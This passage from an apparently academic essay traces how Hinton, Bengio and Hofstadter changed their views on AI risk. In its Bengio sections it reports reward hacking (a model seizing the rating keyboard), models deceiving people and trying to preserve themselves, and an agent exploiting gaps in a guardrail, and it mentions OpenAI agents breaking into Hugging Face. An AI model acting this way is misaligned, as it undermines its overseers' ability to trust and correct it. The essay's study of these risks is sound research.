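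He again argued for an AI regulator in a *Guardian* interview in early November, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He used the example of thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, to say that releasing a product and suing the maker afterwards "isn't the right way to do it".

Later that month he told Britain's Channel 4 News that the race to develop AI should slow down. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian account of the interview, he opposed moving to recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems build their own successors without human help, unless strict rules and reliable safeguards were in place. He also rejected the argument that Western companies must press on so that China does not overtake them. In 2023 he had cited China as his reason for not signing the pause letter. These positions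 are compatible, since a person can predict that China will not stop and still deny that this justifies a race. But he had moved from explaining why a slowdown would not happen to asking for one.

Hinton's statements about stopping development altogether are harder to reconcile. Huxiu reports that he insisted AI will not stop and that people should not refuse to use it, because it is too valuable in science, medicine and education. But according to Tom's Guide, he told CNN that it would be "foolish" to go on developing such systems before people know how to live alongside them. He is probably distinguishing between using present AI and developing systems more intelligent than people, as the Statement on Superintelligence does.

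The events of the summer of 2026 seem to have made his warnings more urgent. Hinton compared the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which frightened the public but was not a catastrophe. He told the *Guardian* that an AI "Chernobyl" would follow that year or the next. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026) explains that he meant something like a worldwide power cut, or a hack that brought down the global payment system for a week. He thought the world would recover and its leaders would then come to their senses.

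In the same interview he said that he was not a "doomer". Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports in Romanian that he thought AI could still lead to a wonderful future. He said people would find out within a decade, or sooner, whether they could manage the risks. If they failed, he expected mass unemployment, a huge gap between rich and poor, and a society torn apart. AI could cause these harms while still under somebody's control.

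### Regret and the pleasure of discovery

Reports differ on how Hinton feels about his work. In May 2023 he spoke of regret. In November 2023 Rothman wrote that Hinton had no regrets and had recently answered a journalist's question by sending a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". A few months later Gardels wrote that Hinton had expressed regret over much of his life's work. In January 2026 Hinton told BBC *Newsnight* that he was "very sad" about what AI had become.

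Part of the disagreement may come from the word "regret". A person can wish things had turned out differently without thinking he chose badly. Hinton told Rothman that when he began, nobody thought the technology would succeed, and that later nobody thought it would succeed so quickly. On that account, he made no mistake he could have foreseen. In 2015, though, he foresaw governments using AI to terrorise people and carried on, which is harder to reconcile with having nothing to regret.

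His judgment of AI hardly changed after 2023. He told Rothman that year that it was "not unreasonable" to say people would be better off without AI. Three years later he told the *Guardian* that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". His sense of what he should do changed more. In a documentary released around the time of the *Guardian* interview, he says he has a duty to use his reputation to warn people, according to Știrile ProTV. He still wanted to make discoveries, though. Huxiu reports that in 2026 he was using OpenAI's GPT to test an idea for an algorithm he had thought of 30 years before, and that it finished experiments in minutes that would once have taken him a week.

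### Politics and machine feelings

Hinton's politics have little to do with ChatGPT and changed very little, which helps show how far his change of mind spread. He grew up in a radical family and remembers himself in the 1980s as "this kind of socialist professor", Rothman reports. In 2015 he suspected the National Security Agency of abusing technology. In 2023 he blamed capitalism for the AI race and imagined Vladimir Putin sending autonomous weapons to kill Ukrainians. In 2024 he named Donald Trump and Putin as examples of people who might misuse AI. In November 2026 he wanted an AI disaster to wake up the world's leaders, "except Trump", according to 444.

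He did become harsher about particular companies. When he left Google in 2023, he said that it had done nothing wrong and that competition left it no choice. In 2026 he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks but would "rather have the money", and that he did not trust Altman at all. But he had long distrusted powerful people, and the incidents involving OpenAI had given him a reason to distrust Altman.

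His view of machine feelings is harder to date. He told Rothman that "I feel angry" is shorthand for an inclination to do something aggressive, such as punching someone, if nothing held the speaker back. By this definition, a machine can have feelings if it has inclinations to act. He recalled a 1973 robot that had to assemble a toy car from blocks. Its vision system could not recognise the blocks in a pile, so it knocked the pile apart and spread them over the table. Hinton thought anyone would call a person who did this frustrated.

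A theory that applies to a robot from 1973 does not depend on how capable ChatGPT is. If Hinton first adopted it in 2023, then this belief changed along with his others even though the new evidence had little bearing on it, as the wholesale view predicts. If he had thought this way since the 1970s, this belief did not change. He told the story about the robot from memory in 2023, so it cannot establish when he adopted the theory.

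### The seven beliefs before and after

The "before" column contains only statements that Hinton made before ChatGPT's release, and so leaves out his later memories.

| Belief | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | "No sooner than 2070" (2015) | 20 years or less (March 2023); 5 to 20 years (May 2023) | Large |
| Digital superiority | The largest model is a thousand times smaller than the brain (November 2020) | Digital AI "may soon be much more intelligent than us" (May 2023) | Large, though he did not state the old belief outright |
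| Understanding | Deep learning will do everything, but needs breakthroughs, including for reasoning (November 2020) | Good prediction of the next word requires understanding (November 2023) | Moderate |
| Control belief | Poor record of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, except babies and mothers (2015) | People could probably not stop a superintelligence that wanted control (2024); build in maternal care (August 2025) | Little, apart from the new remedy |
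| Own work | Discovery is "too sweet" to give up (2015) | Regret (May 2023); no regret (November 2023); "very sad" (January 2026) | Unclear |
| Policy | Offered no remedy and called himself hopeless (2015) | Declined a pause (spring 2023); prohibition on superintelligence (October 2025); safety approval before release (October 2026) | Large, mostly after 2023 |
| Overall risk | "Hopeless", with no number (2015) | "Not inconceivable" (March 2023); 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years (December 2024) | Probably higher for the next few decades |

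The evidence on Hinton is strongest for when AI will arrive and whether it can be controlled, because he addressed both in 2015 and again after ChatGPT. It is weakest for overall risk, which depends on the period. Someone who expects AI in 2070 and has no hope that it will go well should give a low risk for the next 30 years and a high one for the next 100. Hinton gave no figure for either period.

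### The four test questions

Hinton was already pessimistic about control before 2022. He said so when a reporter asked him, and he gave the same reason for his pessimism in 2024. This is the clearest finding in his case, and it counts against the idea that his beliefs changed all at once. If they had, he should have been much more confident about control beforehand.

None of Hinton's beliefs that were unrelated to ChatGPT clearly changed when the others did. His politics stayed the same. His claim that AI will seek control and his theory of machine feelings could each have been new in 2023, but there are no earlier statements from him on either subject to compare them with. If evidence emerged that he had rejected both in, say, 2019, the case that his beliefs changed all at once would be much stronger.

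Hinton's views changed quickly at first and then in steps. Between the end of December 2022 and early May 2023, he came to believe in digital superiority, twice shortened his estimate of when it would arrive, and left Google. His beliefs about understanding and digital superiority changed too close together to separate by date, and his own argument links the two. His policy views changed much later, as the piecemeal view predicted. He signed the Statement on Superintelligence more than two years after refusing to sign the pause letter.

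When new evidence arrived, Hinton changed the beliefs it concerned. AI's progress in reasoning and deception made him more worried in 2025, and in 2026 the Hugging Face break-in led him to predict a serious accident and press for regulation. He did not become a doomer, and he still thought AI might bring a wonderful future.

Hinton's case therefore fits piecemeal change best. The view that mainly his speech and feelings changed can't account for his new estimate that a danger he had placed after 2070 was possibly five years away. It does explain how he could call himself hopeless in 2015 and keep working happily for years, which the piecemeal view doesn't explain.

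## Yoshua Bengio, belief by belief

Bengio has explained his change of mind at greater length than Hinton. Before ChatGPT, however, he said less than Hinton in public about whether people could control machines more intelligent than themselves, so much of the evidence about his old opinions comes from his own memory. His fullest account is *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted in August 2023. The interviews he gave and the letters he signed in earlier years allow a partial check on it.

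### What he said before ChatGPT

In 2015 Bengio signed an open letter on AI that came with a detailed list of research priorities. Hinton and LeCun signed it too, according to the blog post *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (May 2015). LeCun stayed calm in 2023, so a signature on this letter is poor evidence that a researcher was worried.

Bengio's views are clearer in a January 2016 interview, Knight's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016). He said some people were "grossly overestimating" AI's progress, and joked that he used to think the field's proper name was "artificial stupidity". When Knight asked whether AI might start to improve itself and become hard to control, Bengio replied that researchers did not build AI that way. Their programs improved very slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways.

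He also said a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it much as a person would, and he thought machines were still far from that. He wanted society to discuss the consequences of AI, but for the foreseeable future he worried more about misuse, such as military uses and manipulative advertising, than about computers taking over.

These answers concern the AI of 2016 and leave open whether Bengio thought people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, an online discussion of the interview, a commenter complained that the interview covered only imminent danger and passed over extinction in the longer run. David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, replied to another reader that he had talked to Bengio about the issue several times and that "he has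 moved on this issue". Krueger did not say what Bengio had come to believe, but he wrote this in 2016, so it is better evidence that Bengio's opinion was already changing than a later recollection would be.

Bengio still described advanced AI as remote. In Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews published in November 2018, he said that "we are far from human-level AI". That autumn he told *MIT Technology Review* that he disliked the idea of an AI race between countries. Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried* quotes him as wanting people to think about building smarter machines and about using them for the well-being of as many people as possible. In March 2019 he was worried about autonomous weapons getting into the wrong hands, according to The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About 'Killer Robots.'*

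It is unclear what Bengio meant by a harsher remark from 2019, when he called fears about loss of control "ridiculous" in the *New York Times*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked him about it in April 2026. Bengio thought he had meant the scenario of the *Terminator* films, including the time travel. But he conceded that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was so far off that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it came.

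### Reading Russell in 2019

Bengio reviewed a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. In his essay he recalls that he understood the argument about misalignment "intellectually" but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He still thought AI research was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

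Bengio gives several reasons for having stayed calm. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He expected people to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought such distant AI would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. In his mid-2023 FAQ, he responds to a similar objection, that nobody could have written airline safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, by saying "I used to think exactly like this".

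Nearly all of these reasons depend on when human-level AI arrives. If it is 10 years away, its benefits may not come long before its dangers, and it will probably resemble the systems already in the laboratory. A person who stops believing it is far off can therefore quickly lose most of the case for staying calm, without broadly revising their other beliefs. None of the reasons is that people could control a superior machine if they had one.

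In the autumn 2023 podcast interview *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"* (Obsolete), Bengio said that 10 years earlier, or perhaps even five, he might have answered that people would simply build AI to do what they wanted. After he read Russell, it "started to dawn" on him that the problem was not so easy. "And so when my timeline changed, like, one plus one equals two," he said. By this account, he had doubted since 2019 that AI would be easy to control and accepted the missing premise, that advanced AI could arrive early, in 2023, as the piecemeal view predicts.

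His other accounts date the doubt later. In the August 2023 essay he describes concluding that year, after further reading, that nobody knows how to control an AI agent. In January 2026 he said that roughly three years earlier he had "started to understand the possibility of catastrophic risks" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). The accounts are consistent if he came to think in 2019 that the problem was hard and in 2023 that nobody was close to solving it, but no statement of his own from 2019 to 2022 confirms the 2019 change.

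### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found unusual cases in which it gave incoherent answers, and he took them as a sign that it was still far from "system 2" ability. Psychologists use this term for slow, deliberate reasoning, as opposed to quick intuition. Bengio had spent almost a decade trying to add this kind of reasoning to neural networks.

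Within a month or two Bengio was impressed. To his surprise, he came to think that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were in effect passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. ChatGPT also came close to meeting the test he had set in 2016, since people could show it a paragraph and ask whatever they liked. So his belief about understanding changed in response to evidence he had said in advance would matter. He remained cautious about the rest, and wrote that ChatGPT usually produced the "appearance" of reasoning.

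GPT-4, released in March 2023, showed clear progress on deliberate reasoning. Bengio thought that OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power and more or better data. This conflicted with what he and several other researchers had argued in print, that such systems lacked ingredients they needed for reasoning. He had also worked for more than two years on a new way to train large networks, which he thought might close the remaining gap in reasoning. Most people who tried GPT-4 had no such private evidence, which helps explain why it changed his views more than theirs.

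Bengio's estimate of when human-level AI would arrive fell from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. The FAQ gave the same new range with 95 per cent confidence, and put the old one at 20 to 100 years with no confidence level. If the old range also had 90 per cent confidence, and the remaining 10 per cent in each case is split equally between earlier and later dates, his estimated chance of arrival within 20 years rose from 5 to 95 per cent.

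That change took the odds from 1:19 to 19:1, so by Bayes' theorem the evidence had to be 19 × 19 = 361 times more probable if human-level AI was near than if it was not. With four independent observations, each would have to be about 4.4 times more probable if it was near. Bengio could list four: mastery of language, apparent reasoning, the improvement in GPT-4 and the promise of his own method. But the first three came from one family of models, so they were hardly independent. Either he found the evidence exceptionally strong, or his old range had been too confident. The second explanation fits his later admission that he had not wanted to look closely.

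A change of this size could have alarmed him even if his opinion about control had stayed the same. Growiec and Prettner's illustrative values for Bengio imply a 37.5 per cent chance of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives. If that figure stayed the same while the chance of arrival within 20 years rose from 5 to 95 per cent, the overall risk for that period would rise from about 2 to about 36 per cent.

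Bengio signed the pause letter at the end of March, and the reasons he gives are mostly about misuse. Language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and bad actors could one day use that knowledge against democracy or public safety. Careful prompting or a little further training could make a harmless system malicious, for almost no money and with less skill than before. He also worried about loss of control, since Auto-GPT had shown how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent. He had worried about misuse since at least 2016, and his shorter timeline for advanced AI made that worry urgent.

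### How sudden it was

In the essay, Bengio says that his concern grew "gradually" during the winter and spring of 2023, and that he "slowly" changed his views about what his research could lead to. TIME reported in September 2023 that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, then needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust intellectually and emotionally. Both accounts can be true if he felt alarmed before he had worked out why, but they disagree about the first days, when he says he was busy finding faults with ChatGPT.

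His later accounts are more dramatic. In a TED talk of April 2025, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), he described an afternoon in January 2023 when his grandson Clarence was playing with old toys and he himself was playing with a new one, ChatGPT. He realised that progress was faster than he had expected, and saw how it could go wrong, because nobody had a way to make sure the technology did not turn against people. In this account his beliefs about arrival time and control change in one scene, whereas in the essay he reaches his conclusion about control months later, after the pause letter and more reading.

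The date of the scene is credible, because Bengio wrote in August 2023 that his grandchild was 20 months old, so the boy was about 13 months old that January. The order of events is less certain. The 2023 version deserves more trust because it is closer to the events and less neat. The TED talk alone would suggest that Bengio changed his mind all at once, whereas the essay describes a series of steps over about half a year.

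Bengio seems to have become alarmed about AI independently of Hinton. He told TIME that they had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". He did take one argument from Hinton. In the essay he credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture of May 2023 with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman on digital hardware. He had signed the pause letter two months before the lecture, so he came to believe in digital superiority, or at least found his main argument for it, after revising his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

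### The conclusion about control

After signing the letter, Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". Of his new beliefs, this one matters most for deciding whether he changed his mind all at once or belief by belief, because it does not follow from when advanced AI will arrive.

Bengio was persuaded by two dangers in how language models learn, which he described to Obsolete. The models learn to imitate people, and people have goals, so a model may pursue a harmful goal in the way a person would. Developers then use a form of reinforcement learning to train the model to earn approval. The model may learn to get the approval without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In Bengio's example, it might take control of the keyboard on which people type that its answer was good.

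Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had hoped somebody would have an answer that would reassure him. He talked to people who thought AI would be fine, and those conversations helped him understand the arguments better but didn't change his conclusion. This is how a second change should look under the piecemeal view. An earlier expected arrival time prompted him to read, and the reading changed his mind.

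But most of the arguments weren't new to Bengio. He says he had known of the subject for about a decade. Krueger, while a student, had raised it with him, and he had read Russell. If arguments he had set aside in 2019 convinced him in 2023, a coherence theorist can say it was because they now fitted his other beliefs.

Part of this has a more ordinary explanation. Bengio used to expect human-level AI to differ greatly from existing methods, so he could infer little about it from the known faults of neural networks. After GPT-4 he thought that the missing abilities might come from adding better reasoning to existing models, and that the result would still be a large neural network trained on some objective. Reward hacking and misaligned goals would then be problems for human-level AI too. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were therefore evidence about what kind of machine people would have to control, which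 made old arguments relevant. We can't tell from the evidence how much of his new pessimism came from this reasoning and how much from alarm.

Soon he also worried that even if someone found a recipe for safe AI, others could apply the same methods unsafely. He told Obsolete that these could include criminals and members of a small minority who want AI systems to have their own interests and become independent of people. He thought governments should make it a crime to work towards AI designed to overpower humanity, as they do with human cloning. A chatbot is little evidence for a belief about what people will do with AI, though ChatGPT did make him think about who would use such tools.

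His view of openness changed as well. Before 2023, he writes in the essay, it "never even crossed my mind" that some knowledge could be dangerous or that researchers should withhold some code. In the FAQ he argued that the code and parameters of the most powerful general systems should not be open, and that neutral international organisations should ideally develop them. This was a large step for an academic who had spent his career publishing, but it follows from his other conclusions, since publishing a system makes little sense if nobody can control it and anyone can misuse it.

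### His work, his identity and his grandson

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never told the BBC or anyone else this. He had said that the situation was emotionally hard for people who had built a career and identity around doing something good for society. He was reconsidering whether the race to close the gap between current AI and human intelligence fit his values. Three months later he wrote that AI research "may not be on a good course". He put it more strongly to TIME, comparing himself to a man who thinks he has acted well all his life and then learns that he has been building a bomb.

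Bengio thinks the same pride kept him from taking the danger seriously. He was working to make AI smarter, and people want to feel good about their work. He told 80,000 Hours that money had nothing to do with it. He used the psychologists' term "motivated cognition" with Goldman, explaining that people keep certain thoughts from arising if they threaten their picture of themselves. In Thagard's terms, pride gave extra weight to his belief that his work did good.

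He says that love for his children and grandchild overcame this resistance. He told Wiblin that reason alone is too weak to defeat an emotion that leads a person astray, an idea he credits to Buddhists, and that another emotion has to counter it. *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026) describes his turning point as more emotional than intellectual. He worked out that his grandson would be 21 in 20 years and asked himself whether the boy would have a life and live in a democracy.

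Bengio's figures give some support to the view that his feelings changed more than his beliefs. His grandson was nearly a year old when ChatGPT came out, and his earlier forecast of 20 to 100 years already covered most of the boy's likely lifetime. If his worry had depended only on the forecast, he should have been worried about his grandson in the summer of 2022. He was not, or not enough to change his work. ChatGPT must therefore have done more than change his forecast. It also made the danger vivid, and after that he kept thinking about the child.

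Bengio is also wary of his own explanation, and wrote in 2023 that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking. His account of overcoming a bias reflects badly on him in 2019 but well on him now. If he finds love a more acceptable motive than fear, he could misidentify what changed his mind as easily as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects misidentified the causes of their own behavior.

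Bengio could justify changing course without a high estimate of the danger. In the essay he recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take every precaution. Bengio holds that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that decision-makers should prepare for what might happen. Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance implies that someone can act as Szilard advised while agreeing with Fermi about the odds.

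### Scientist AI

In September 2023 TIME reported that Bengio intended to shift his research towards technical safety. That November he accepted a commission to lead an international summary of the science on advanced AI's capabilities and risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. In the April 2025 talk he said his main worry had shifted from AI's growing capability to its growing agency, meaning its power to plan and act. He cited a study in which the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, and others in which models had deceived people and tried to preserve themselves.

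In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop an alternative he calls "Scientist AI". Fortune (2025) put its starting funds at $30 million. A company trains a language model to predict what a person would write next, and then to produce answers that people reward. Scientist AI would learn to estimate what is true. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), the summary by 80,000 Hours of its interview, explains how this would work:

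1. Engineers label the training text. Most of it becomes reports that somebody said something. A smaller part, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements, counts as established fact.
2. The network learns to give a probability to any statement in ordinary language, and to explain why people said what they said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief.
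3. The network also estimates how far to trust its own answer.
4. As a guardrail, it judges the actions that another AI system proposes. If harm is too probable, or the network is too unsure, the guardrail blocks the action.

Bengio argues that a network like this would have no preference about how the world turns out, just as a weather model has no preference about rain, and so would have no reason to lie. Wiblin raised the worry that a clever agent could find gaps in the guardrail. Bengio agreed that no guardrail would be perfect against a separately trained opponent. He proposes making the agent and the guardrail parts of one network and training them together, so that training never rewards the agent for exploiting the guardrail's mistakes.

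Bengio says he can prove, under stated conditions, that such a system has an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal of its own accord. He means a goal that a network with random initial settings could reach only by extraordinary luck. The proof would not cover a person who uses the system to do harm or removes the guardrail. When he spoke to Wiblin in April 2026, he had not published the mathematics. Critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice, and expect it to come too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but training a model as large as those of the leading companies would cost billions.

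Bengio had the idea earlier than he sometimes remembers. He told Goldman that three years earlier he "had no notion" of how to fix the problem, and told Wiblin that he had held the basic intuitions for almost two years, which would date them to mid-2024. But he had already suggested, in his mid-2023 FAQ, AI systems that would only try to understand the world and answer questions with well-founded probabilities.

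He did change his mind about agents. In 2023 he was pessimistic partly because a safe oracle could easily be turned into an agent. By 2026 he was proposing to do this himself, by asking the honest predictor which actions would probably achieve a user's goal safely, and he believed the guarantees would carry over to the agent.

### Hope, and what it rests on

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of the work on Scientist AI. He was more specific with Wiblin, crediting about eight months of mathematics that had turned an intuition into precise conditions.

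The hope applies to one method, not to the systems that companies are building. That same month, Pomeroy and Whiting quoted him as saying there are theoretical reasons to be almost sure that neural networks will not behave well. In April, he described the companies' patching of faults as a game of cat and mouse that a clever enough AI would win. So he had become more confident that people could build controllable superhuman AI, but no more confident that they would.

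His other beliefs did not soften. He still expected serious dangers soon, and in October 2025 he had told Fortune they could appear within 5 to 10 years, or sooner. He asked companies not to let untrusted AI systems design their successors. He wanted a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

Bengio's new hope did change one of his other beliefs. He now thought that a small group using AI to impose a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because, he said, he saw a way to avoid losing control. That ranking could change even if he thought dictatorship no more likely than before. He was also already concerned about concentrated power. In the FAQ he had discussed the concentration of expertise, capital and power as an existing harm, and in 2023 he warned Obsolete about an authoritarian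 world government that used AI to watch everyone.

Bengio's record still gives coherence theorists some support, because his judgment of his work and his opinion of the danger agreed each time. In 2019 he was content with his work and not much worried, and in 2023 he doubted his work and was alarmed. By 2026 he was spending nearly all his time, apart from policy, on a method of his own, and that method gave him hope. He told Wiblin that wanting to feel good about one's work biases people, "including me". He also admitted to Goldman that few people who focus on catastrophic AI risk share his confidence.

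However, Bengio did not soften his demands on governments and companies, as he probably would have if his whole outlook had brightened. In the 2026 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, Hampson quotes him on the "Goldilocks accident" that worried scientists hope for, large enough to wake people up but too small to do serious damage. He feared that people would instead get used to the danger gradually. In June 2026, according to *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026), an online summary of a Bloomberg interview, he described lying and self-preservation in leading models as red lines that had been crossed. He also called Anthropic's model Mythos a turning point for AI as a weapon.

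### The seven beliefs before and after

The "before" column again leaves out everything that Bengio only remembered later.

| Belief | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | Told Ford that human-level AI was far off (November 2018) | 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence (August 2023) | Large, though the old estimate had no number |
| Digital superiority | No dated statement | Human-level AI will automatically become superhuman (August 2023) | Unclear |
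| Understanding | Machines are far from answering any question about a paragraph (January 2016) | Mastery of language and the appearance of reasoning (August 2023) | Large |
| Control belief | Runaway self-improvement is "not how AI is built these days" (January 2016) | Nobody knows how to control an AI agent (August 2023); a technical solution exists (January 2026) | More pessimistic, then more hopeful |
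| Own work | Build smarter machines and use them for everyone's well-being (November 2018) | AI research may not be on a good course (August 2023); works on Scientist AI (2026) | Large |
| Policy | A collective response to misuse (January 2016) | A six-month pause (March 2023); a treaty on advanced AI (April 2026) | Extended |
| Overall risk | Misuse is a greater worry than a takeover (January 2016) | Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable (October 2025) | Higher, but hard to measure |

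Bengio's view of the overall risk is the hardest to trace. Wiblin recalled that in a 2023 interview Bengio had put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and asked whether his estimate had since gone up or down. Bengio declined to say, because he thought there were no data to calculate it from. He added that he would still act on any probability much larger than 10⁻²⁰.

His support for regulation and his concern about social harms hardly changed, except in scope. He helped start the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. He already wanted governments to restrain AI, so he could sign the pause letter without changing his mind about regulation. In the FAQ he refused to choose between present harms and future catastrophes, and asked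 whether people should ignore rising seas because climate change is already causing droughts.

### How the record fits the three views

It is uncertain whether Bengio was pessimistic about control before 2022. Hinton told a reporter in 2015 that he doubted people could control superior machines, but Bengio has no comparable statement on record. Bengio's own memories and Krueger's comment suggest that he had begun to doubt that people could control such machines but had not pursued the thought. This fits the piecemeal view, which allows for an undecided researcher. It is harder to square with the view that only speech and feeling changed, because Bengio did not say he was worried when interviewers asked him. He also had no employer to protect, so freedom to speak explains little about him.

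Bengio had a reason to change most of the beliefs he changed in 2023. ChatGPT was direct evidence about how much AI systems understand and how soon human-level AI might arrive. His new views on policy, openness and his own work followed from those two changes and from the risk of misuse. The exception is his belief about whether AI can be controlled. The case that he changed his mind all at once is strongest there, because within a few months he accepted arguments he had known for years. But he read further before accepting them, and he had a sound reason to think they had become more relevant.

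Bengio changed his mind in steps, according to what he wrote within a year of the changes, but quickly enough that he now remembers some of them as a single moment. When new evidence and new mathematics arrived in 2025 and 2026, he adjusted his views on agents and control but did not change his views on timing and regulation.

On balance, Bengio changed his mind belief by belief, as Hinton did. His view on control probably changed more than Hinton's, though this is harder to prove because the record is thinner. Emotion also played a larger part in his case than in Hinton's. A forecast had already placed the danger within his grandson's lifetime, but it did not trouble him until a chatbot made it seem real.

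## Douglas Hofstadter and later cases among safety researchers

Hofstadter's is the best candidate for a wholesale change of mind. Hinton and Bengio could give reasons for most of the beliefs they changed, but Hofstadter described something closer to a collapse. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview released at the end of June 2023, he said that his "whole intellectual edifice" was giving way. He called it traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

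By contrast, Paul Christiano and Alex Turner both worked on AI safety and knew the arguments for catastrophic risk long before they gave their starkest warnings in 2026, so their alarm cannot have come from hearing those arguments for the first time.

### Rigid machines and meaningful words

Hofstadter learned to program at 15, around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. He came to think of AI as the attempt to make very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. In 2023 he recalled that he had expected this to take hundreds of years. He had seen no reason in principle why computers could not rival people, but the goal seemed so remote that it did not worry him.

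By June 2023 Hofstadter had no settled forecast. Part of him said five years, part said 20, and part had no idea. He also thought machines might very soon be far more intelligent than people, which he had never imagined. He had considered human-level AI remote because computers were rigid. ChatGPT was not rigid, which explains why his views changed.

Hofstadter also changed his mind about whether chatbots understand, but he kept his old standard for meaning. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, some of them funny, and wondered how it differed from him. He decided that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world over a long time, which the program's words did not. He discussed this idea at length in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and in 2023 he thought the chatbots' words largely met the standard.

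From there he reasoned that if the words have meaning, there are ideas behind them; if there are ideas, there is thinking; and if there is thinking, there is some degree of consciousness. He called this a "slippery slope" and said nobody knew how far down it the chatbots were. He had also seen ChatGPT offer a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1.

One observation changed several of his beliefs, but each change followed from the one before, so this part of his shift was piecemeal. Critics of language models would reject the first step. They could say that a system trained on text tracks what people write about the world rather than the world itself.

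### A lower opinion of people

The chatbots also changed Hofstadter's view of the human mind. He told Kim that it was perhaps less mysterious and less complex than he had believed when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and a later book, *I Am a Strange Loop*. Evidence about AI bears on this only indirectly. If a fairly simple design can produce fluent language, fluency is no longer a reason to think that the mind is enormously complex, but this does not show that it isn't.

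Hofstadter was particularly troubled that signals in a language model's network travel in only one direction, from input to output. He had built his theory of the self on loops, in which a system comes to represent itself. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of a one-way network, and concluded that he had been naive.

Hofstadter may have conceded too much. A chatbot writes its answer a piece at a time, and its network reads all the text so far before producing each new piece. The calculation for one piece runs one way, but the whole answer comes out of a loop, though a much simpler one than those in a brain. Hofstadter could have pointed to this and kept his theory. He said only that he had misjudged what one-way networks could do, and did not say that he had abandoned the theory.

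His remarks about human worth go furthest beyond the evidence. He said that people forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves all the time. He did not want to say that they deserved to be eclipsed, but "it almost feels that way". He had always known these facts about people, and chatbots had not changed them. In 2023 he was giving them new weight, much as the students in the mock libel case changed their minds about whether the internet resembles a newspaper.

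His mood is another possible explanation. He told Kim that he thought about AI practically every day and had not been so depressed for a very long time. A depressed person may think less of himself and everybody else without inferring anything from a chatbot's behaviour. Thagard's later model, which includes emotion, could treat the depression as part of a wholesale change. The depression also fits the view that Hofstadter's feelings changed more than his beliefs, and one interview is not enough to show which account is right.

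### How old the fear was

By his own account, Hofstadter changed his mind more gradually than the word "collapsing" suggests. He said certain systems had started to give him pause "maybe 20 years ago". His examples began with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and went on through programs that beat the best Go players to machine translation and poetry. If his doubts began with Deep Blue, they had been growing for 26 years.

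According to the post that brought the interview to wide attention in July 2023, Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. In public he had energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the model behind ChatGPT. These positions are compatible, because someone can think a program is shallow and still be frightened by how fast such programs improve. But part of what happened in 2023 was that he said openly what he had been telling friends for nine years.

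They also affect how to read his old forecast. If he was already frightened in 2014, "hundreds of years" probably describes what he thought in the decades around *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, not just before ChatGPT. When he told Kim how his beliefs had changed, he was comparing 2023 with a time long before. This is the case Laudan warned about, in which a person compares only the two ends of a long process and so thinks everything changed at once.

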